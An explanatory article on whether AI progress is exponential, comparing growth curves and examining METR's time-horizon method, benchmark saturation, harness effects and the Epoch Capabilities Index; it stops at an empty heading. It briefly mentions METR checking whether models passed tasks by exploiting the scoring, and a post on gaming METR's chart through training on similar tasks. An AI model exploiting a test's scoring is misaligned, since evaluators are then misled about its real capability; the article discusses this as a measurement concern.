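# Is AI progress exponential? Trend models, their evidence, and what they mean for people who track AI

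## Growth curves and what each one predicts

Researchers, companies and investors often call progress in artificial intelligence (AI) exponential. They mean that capability, or what AI systems can do when tested, multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Much of the case rests on work by METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California. METR gives AI models tasks that skilled people have also done and estimates a "50% time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. On METR's earlier chart, horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results, which include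 far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities in the update still follow an exponential path, while models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

Whether AI progress is exponential matters to anyone who plans around it. Investors and AI companies study METR's chart closely, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* links it to hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres and chips. But quite different curves fit the same past measurements and then diverge within a year or two.

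On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted how long a software task the best AI model could complete by the end of the year. The leading model stood at about five hours. That length had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which would give somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she raised her forecast to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her software forecasts "much too conservative". A doubling every four months from the same starting point would have given 40 hours. Both the 24-hour and 40-hour figures assume exponential growth, and a different kind of curve can change the answer much more.

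An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is one at or near the best measured performance when it is released, and it loses the label as better models come out. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is nowhere near the frontier now. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models much as an exam is used to compare students. A reasoning model is trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI publicly introduced this type in September 2024 with a preview of its model o1, and several measures of capability have risen faster since then.

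### Five curves through two points

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 1 hour today and 8 hours a year from now. These numbers are invented, but doubling every four months would produce the same eightfold rise in a year. Let *t* be the number of years from today. What will the horizon be at *t* = 2?

Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period. Here it adds 7 hours a year to a starting value of 1 hour, which gives 1 + 7t hours after t years, or 15 hours after two years.

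A power law makes one quantity vary as a fixed power of another. With time as the other quantity, (1 + t)³ passes through both points and reaches 27 hours. Growth of this kind gets steeper in hours but slower in proportion: the horizon multiplies by 8 in the first year and by a little over 3 in the second. (In AI research "power law" more often describes how a model's errors fall as developers use more computing power, which is a separate matter from growth over time.)

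A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its current size, so it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. For example, a value that starts at 1 hour and grows eightfold each year is 8ᵗ hours after t years, which gives 64 hours at the end of the second year.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out much like an exponential, slows after its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling, because its growth depends on both the size already reached and the room left. With a ceiling of 16 hours, the formula is 16/(1 + 15¹⁻ᵗ). The 8-hour measurement falls at the midpoint, the second year ends at 15 hours, and the curve barely rises after that. The ceiling of 16 hours was a choice, since the two measurements do not determine it. A ceiling of 160 hours fits them just as well and gives about 49 hours at the end of year two, which is not far from the exponential.

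*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models overall capability as the product of several components, each with its own S-curve. The paper proves that this product grows exponentially at first, keeps growing with a shrinking exponential base as one component after another flattens, and levels off once the last has passed its inflection point. A long exponential record is therefore compatible with a later plateau, but does not by itself make one likely.

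In hyperbolic growth, the proportional growth rate rises as the quantity rises. The formula 1/(1 − 7t/8) also gives 1 hour today and 8 hours in a year. Its first doubling takes almost seven months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 8/7 of a year, or about 14 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. No physical process does this, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, note that frictions in finite systems usually slow growth long before the infinite point, which turns the hyperbola into another S-curve. People still fit hyperbolas because they can describe a stretch of history fairly well.

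| Curve | Formula (hours) | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 7t | 4.5 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Power law in time | (1 + t)³ | 3.4 | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| Exponential | 8ᵗ | 2.8 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Logistic, ceiling 16 | 16/(1 + 15¹⁻ᵗ) | 3.3 | 8 | 15 | 15.9 |
| Hyperbola | 1/(1 − 7t/8) | 1.8 | 8 | none (infinite at about 14 months) | none |

The order of the curves reverses at the second measurement. The hyperbola is lowest at six months but highest just after twelve, while the straight line is highest at six months but ends up far below the exponential. Slow progress in the first six months therefore doesn't imply slow progress in the second year. The linear and logistic curves have the same value at the end of year two and diverge only in year three, so a forecaster using the wrong one could be right about 2028 and badly wrong about 2029.

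In theory, a third measurement halfway through the first year would help. The five values at six months range from 1.8 to 4.5 hours, a factor of 2.5, though the power law and the logistic curve nearly coincide. Real estimates are often much less precise. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than twelve. An estimate that uncertain could not distinguish any of these curves from the others.

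A longer record narrows the choice of curve but does not settle it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, tested eight curves on four measures of capability, scoring each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. On three of the four measures, progress had sped up and a straight line did poorly. For any single measure, though, several of the faster curves did well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight was a logistic growth curve, so the test provides little evidence about whether progress will reach a ceiling.

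### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. In months, it equals 12 divided by the number of doublings in the yearly growth factor. A factor of 8 is three doublings, so the doubling time is four months. This conversion is useful because writers use both forms. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, puts recent growth in time horizons at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times a year before 2024. This means the doubling time fell from roughly seven and a half months to three and a half.

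Exponential trends can last a long time. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, saw the density of components on a computer chip double roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. The pattern, known as Moore's law, lasted more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express. Its pace was slower than AI's, however. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, doubling roughly every 20 months.

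Only an exponential has a constant doubling time. In the worked example, the straight line takes less than two months to go from 1 hour to 2, about three and a half more to reach 4, almost seven more to reach 8 and nearly fourteen more to reach 16. The hyperbola takes almost seven months to go from 1 hour to 2, about three and a half more to reach 4 and less than two more to reach 8. "Superexponential" means any growth whose doubling time shortens, including cases much milder than the hyperbola.

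Even mild shortening of the doubling time changes the predicted dates a great deal. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox starts from the 12-hour horizon of early 2026 and a long-run doubling time of about seven months. If the trend continues, Fox expects models to manage a week of human work in 2028, a month in 2029, and a year in 2031. (These dates seem to count a week as 168 hours. On the same trend, models would manage a 40-hour working week in early 2027.) With a doubling every four months, the year-long task moves from 2031 to 2029. If each doubling then takes a tenth less time than the one before, it moves to 2028. The blogger thezvi makes the general point in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast growth accelerates lead to dramatic differences in when things happen.

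Exponential growth is hard to read on an ordinary chart, where equal distances stand for equal amounts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At one centimetre to the hour, Opus 4.6 would be 12 centimetres high, o1 less than 7 millimetres, and GPT-4 well under a millimetre. Everything before 2024 looks like zero, so the steady multiplication seems to be a sudden explosion.

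On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by a given factor always covers the same distance. The step from 30 seconds to 4 minutes, which is three doublings, is as tall as the step from 3 hours to 24 hours. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The linear, power-law and logistic curves in the example bend downwards on this scale, and the hyperbola bends upwards. All five curves rise by three doublings in the first year. In the second year, the exponential rises by three more, the power law by about one and three-quarters, and the linear and logistic curves by slightly less than one.

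A log scale makes large differences look small. A model that falls half a doubling below the exponential at the end of year two appears just under the line, but its horizon is 45 hours instead of 64.

The same trend can correctly be called linear or exponential, depending on whether the data is log-transformed. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting trends, so a "linear" trend in that analysis means exponential growth in hours. An "exponential" trend means that the number of doublings per year itself grows exponentially.

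### Inputs, capability and effects

"AI is growing exponentially" can be a claim about what goes into AI systems, what they can do, or how they affect the economy. People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

The case for exponential growth is strongest for inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", the computing power available for AI, adjusted for more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They call this figure conservative and stress that each factor behind it is uncertain.

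How fast capability grows depends on how it responds to effective compute. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a test score, then tenfold growth a year raises the score by 10 points a year, which is a straight line. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues regard both outcomes, and anything between them, as possible.

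AI capabilities can also start improving at a different rate when the growth rate of computing power hasn't changed. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about that estimate.

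Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders are poorly placed to settle the question.

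AI usage is also a poor proxy for capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use of AI agents, priced at list rates, rose 62% between September and October 2026. The agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours took seven months to double, from 23% in March to 46% in October. Extrapolating the usage figures would therefore produce a much steeper curve than extrapolating the success rates.

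Genewein and colleagues say that forecasting economic effects, such as changes in jobs and output, requires additional assumptions, partly because the tasks that still require people would become bottlenecks. For example, if AI instantly does nine-tenths of the work on a project and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes one-tenth as long. Further growth in the time horizon doesn't shorten it any more until AI can take over some of the remaining tenth.

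Firms also have to decide to give AI the work. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of METR's range, with some successes on tasks of roughly 16 hours. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued at the time that such a record alone would not persuade American companies to let AI work unsupervised.

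## What the vertical axis of a progress chart measures

Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on what the vertical axis measures. A chart can show models' percentage score on a benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks that models complete, and the same models can produce a different curve on each.

### Percentage scores

A percentage score can't go above 100%, so its curve has to flatten eventually, however fast the models are improving. The curve also starts out flat, because every model scores near zero while the test is far too hard. In between it climbs, so the whole curve is S-shaped.

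In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, published four charts of benchmark scores with exponential curves drawn through them. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects that such curves rise past the maximum possible score. The curve for GDPval, which compares AI work with that of human experts, doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% around 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the curve ran above the scores of the latest eight models. The post argues that a logistic curve suits all four charts better and takes this as evidence that AI progress is slowing.

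The objection to the curves is sound, but it doesn't show that progress is slowing. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, and each rise multiplies its ratio of right to wrong answers by about 7.4. Its yearly scores could be roughly 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The first three scores look like exponential growth and the last three look like a plateau, even though ability rises at a constant pace.

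Recent benchmarks have gone through this whole curve very quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

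The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key can change the shape of the curve by keeping even a perfect model below 100%. Guessing can also raise the lowest expected score above zero, to 25% on questions with four options.

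ARC-AGI-3 had an even shorter run. It is the first interactive benchmark from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs puzzles people can solve without special knowledge. It puts a model into unfamiliar games and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's launch paper gives a best score of 0.5% at the release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In September, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test conditions.

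Once a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one, and the scores on the two aren't comparable. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, this leaves a series of short, separate curves instead of one long trend line.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's two scores come from the same model in different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test and manages the text it can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

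The two headline runs also used different reasoning settings, with the maximum for the 62.7% run and "high" for the 99.9% run. But Astra scored 98.6% in the adapter at the maximum setting, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had already found a large harness effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and its oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to interpret each game afresh on every turn, with only a partial record of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead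 of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize defends its minimal harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because a future AI that could learn any human skill should be able to manage with it. OpenAI prefers the settings its customers use. Both results are worth knowing, but a trend line needs the same harness at every point. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large, and it leaves room on the scale for the next model to improve.

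### Indices with no natural unit

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for joining the separate curves. Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks.

The method resembles item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In the ECI, AI models are the test-takers and each benchmark plays the part of one question. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

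score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how sharply the score responds to a difference between them. With α = 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%. With α = 4 it scores 98%. A steep benchmark, whose tasks are all about equally hard, therefore saturates soon after models begin to make headway on it. Statisticians call this a two-parameter model because each test item has two parameters, its difficulty and its slope. (The scores in the earlier example, from 2% to 98%, follow from this formula with α = 2 and a gain of one unit a year.)

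Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities and difficulties from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They searched for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduced those scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared on one scale, because other models were tested on both of their benchmarks. This lets the index cover a much longer period than any one benchmark.

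The scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, however. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of an older benchmark called WinoGrande. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5's score is 46% higher on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, but these percentages depend on where zero was set, so neither measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. For the same reason, the ECI has no meaningful doubling time.

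Differences on the index are more meaningful. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. By that measure, progress has been steady since September 2024, with the best ECI score rising 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

But the equal spacing comes from the formula, which assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. A different S-shaped curve would keep the models in much the same order but change the gaps between them. The formula also gives each model a single number, which describes some models better than others. Claude models scored above the formula's predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below them on GeoBench, which involves images.

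METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before depends on the scale used. Infobae reports that the speed-up on Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because this figure is the ratio of two slopes, changing the index's unit or zero point would leave it at 1.9, but stretching the top of the scale relative to the bottom would change it. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

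### Task length

Task length avoids several of these problems. An hour is a natural unit, zero hours means no time at all, and tasks have no maximum length. It makes sense to say that one model's time horizon is twice another's.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that linear growth in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest, where capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their formula gives the horizon, in minutes, as e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the capability score, so adding one unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40.

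| Model | Release | Capability (Ho and colleagues) | Horizon from their formula | METR's estimate (from Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3 hours |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, capability rises by about one unit while task length grows 45-fold. Either column could be plotted as a chart of AI progress, and readers would get very different impressions. When Epoch AI launched its public index, a doubling of METR's horizon corresponded to a gain of about 5 points. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to a doubling roughly every four months.

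Measuring progress in hours also has drawbacks. The scale has no upper limit, but any particular set of tasks can only measure models up to the difficulty of its hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had at the time, which, as Lee explains, made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's horizon. Kinniment and colleagues mention the problem in the title of METR's November update, which describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

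The number of hours also depends on whom METR times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A small change is expected, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts a line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. However, doublings may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

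### Does METR's method create the exponential?

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, argues that people read far too much into METR's chart. During 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and their topics were public. A company that trained its models on similar problems could raise their horizons considerably if they solved one or two more of METR's tasks. This could happen unintentionally, since AI companies want their models to be good at such work anyway.

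The post's deeper criticism concerns METR's assumption that a model's chance of success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer. METR reads the horizon off that curve. The exponential trend still appeared when the author ignored which tasks each model had solved and used only its overall percentage, the task lengths and a fixed slope for the curve. The author suspected that the trend followed almost automatically from the logistic assumption, and that horizons added little to plain accuracy.

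A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied in the comments that the logistic curve wasn't responsible. The employee replaced it with a crude straight-line fit and still got exponential growth. Another commenter had assumed no particular curve and found a similar trend with wider error margins. The METR employee attributed the exponential growth to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. After these checks, the post's author moved towards the view that the logistic fit doesn't matter.

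A benchmark might have 16 tasks that take people 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, up to about 9 hours. If a new model comes out every four months and solves one more task than the last, the next longest, the score rises in a straight line, by 6.25 percentage points each time, while the length of the longest task solved grows exponentially, doubling each time.

If the same models were tested on 16 tasks that take 1 hour, 2 hours, 3 hours and so on up to 16, their raw scores would rise exponentially until they reached 100%. A model that can handle one-hour tasks would score 6.25%. Four months later, its successor would handle two-hour tasks and score 12.5%, and the next two models would score 25% and 50%. The choice of tasks changes the shape of the score curve, but the length of task the models can handle grows at the same rate. So the even spacing of METR's tasks on a log scale explains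 why its raw scores rise in a straight line, but it doesn't cause the doubling in hours.

The doubling was also not bound to happen. Models could have stopped improving for a year. Long tasks could also have been no harder for them than short ones, in which case a horizon would mean very little. One commenter gives the example of a calculator. Long multiplication takes a person more time as the numbers grow, but the calculator succeeds at all of it until the result no longer fits. METR's method works only because its longer tasks tend to be harder for AI. The complaint about the 14 tasks is still valid, and one of the original METR paper's authors agreed in the comments that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons for caution.

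### A scale for general capability

Another commenter on *How to game the METR plot* doubts that any chart can show how fast AI is becoming more capable in general, which is what many people who look at these charts want to know. The commenter argues that intellectual ability has no proper unit, unlike running speed or lifting strength. Someone with double your chess rating, for example, isn't twice as good at chess. A benchmark score could relate to practical importance in almost any way, as long as higher scores are better. On a test of scientific breakthroughs, the first success might matter enormously and later ones much less. On a task where mistakes have very serious consequences, every score below 99.9% might be about equally useless.

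Second Thoughts gives the example of language models, which by 2018 were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still no use for most tasks.

Time horizons seem to avoid this problem because hours can double, but the commenter points out that the results depend heavily on how scores are converted to hours. On METR's tasks, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. In hours, Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. Progress in 2025 therefore looks disappointing when measured in scores but extraordinary when measured in hours. The commenter didn't think AI had become three times as capable, and doubted that a programmer who solved 75% of the tasks would be three times as good as one who solved 65%.

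Treating hours as a direct measure of capability leads to odd results. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. If hours measure capability directly, AI gained as much in those two months as in its entire history before them. The same is true of any exponential, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

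One of the people who built METR's tasks said that a model with twice the horizon shouldn't be expected to feel twice as good. A person working with the better model has to step in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because there is more code to understand and it fails in more complicated ways. The commenter guessed that on tasks much longer than the model's horizon, a doubling might speed up the work by only about 1.2 times. The commenter also suggested why human time might grow exponentially with difficulty. A task at one level of complexity often consists of several tasks from the level below, as buying groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each level takes several times as long as the last, then steady progress through the levels will appear as exponential growth when tasks are measured in human hours.

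That supports the objection as much as it answers it, since "steady" and "exponential" turn out to describe the same progress. The best answer is that many practical questions don't need a scale for general capability. Changing the axis changes the shape of a curve but not the date on which it passes a given mark. Whether AI can do a particular week-long programming job by the end of 2027 has the same answer on a linear chart, a logarithmic one or the ECI. Someone planning for that job can use METR's trend without believing that hours measure intelligence. But anyone who says that AI in general is improving exponentially, or that it is speeding up, has to name the scale.

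## How a model's time horizon is estimated, and how precise it is

The hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models typically finish the tasks they get right several times faster than people do.

METR introduced this scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what scores on ordinary benchmarks meant in the real world. To place a model on the scale, METR assembles a set of tasks, assigns each a human completion time, has the model attempt them repeatedly, and fits a curve to the results. Each step can introduce error.

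### Tasks and human times

Most of the published estimates come from a set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) released it in January to replace a set of 170, and it has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The shortest tasks take about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

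A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, since each fix may reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

METR times paid professionals doing the tasks, with about four attempts at a typical task. It takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs nine, the geometric mean is three hours and the ordinary average is five. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate.

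These professionals are new to the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its own peers. METR says that its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. These contractors may well be faster than typical programmers, which would make the tasks look shorter and every model's horizon too low. An error of the same percentage on every task would leave the growth rate unchanged, but METR might have used stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler warns that this could change the doubling time, but couldn't test for it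 with the public data.

### The model's attempts

METR first connects the model to a harness, tries it on a small set of practice tasks, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set. METR reports six runs per task, but wrote in a March 2026 note that eight is typical. In each run the model works on its own until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text.

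Staff then check whether the model had enough resources for the tasks and whether it passed any by exploiting the scoring. The runs should take about a day, but software breaks and tasks need repair, so the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't evaluate every important model. As of August 2026 it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the best model on its chart may not be the best available.

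### From success rates to hours

The result is a success rate for each task. METR assumes that this rate falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. The formula has the same form as the one used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, including the S-shaped function σ, but METR takes a task's difficulty from the human time instead of estimating it from the models' scores.

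The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are (h/t)^β. When the task length equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1 and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours, two possible slopes give these success rates:

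| Human time for the task | β = 1 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 98% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 75% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 33% | 38% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h(1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β = 1 and about 1.7 hours when β = 0.7. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in the length of task they complete reliably.

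Actual slopes are shallower still. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which corresponds to β of about 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar gap on the older task set. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was a record at the time, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was similar to that of older models.

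Many employers would care more about a 99% horizon. For Opus 4.6 the formula would put it at about 20 seconds, but that estimate is too unreliable to use. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other. The 228 tasks fall into about 80 families, and each task's weight is proportional to one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks has as much influence as four unrelated ones.

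The 50% is an average over tasks that vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. (The estimate of about three hours given earlier is a later one.) On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if GPT-5 fails at a two-hour task, running it again may not help.

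### Confidence intervals

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data. For each resample, it draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits a new curve. A family can appear more than once in a resample or not at all. If the horizon changes a lot between resamples, the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the set.

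A typical interval extends about a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6, it extends a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and a factor of 5.5 above it. The interval is lopsided because Opus 4.6 failed few of the long tasks, and a random draw that leaves out some of those failures produces a much longer horizon. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted on Twitter that the measurement was literally "extremely noisy".

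These intervals account for chance in the selection of tasks and in the model's attempts, but not for errors in the human times or for the possibility that the logistic curve is wrong. In March 2026, METR published a note on how much the estimates change under different analysis choices. Much of it concerns Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and whose estimate was the most sensitive to those choices.

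### The slope of the curve

METR examined the method after finding a mistake in its own analysis. Until 3 March 2026, its software included a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties to keep estimates stable, but this one made every fitted curve a little too shallow. That raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered 80% horizons generally. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

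Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. AI models sometimes fail at tasks that should be trivial for them, but the logistic curve puts the chance of success on very short tasks close to 100%. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model manages only 90%, making the whole curve shallower can greatly improve the fit. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weaker model, the many longer tasks it fails would limit this effect, but for Opus 4.6 there were few such tasks, and none longer than 30 hours.

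The note shows the problem by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

METR also tried other curves, including some that leave more room for failure on easy tasks and some that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. METR then removed one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and checked how well it predicted the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all models predicted best. On the note's figures, this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, which is a good reason to treat the 12-hour figure as high.

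### A handful of public tasks

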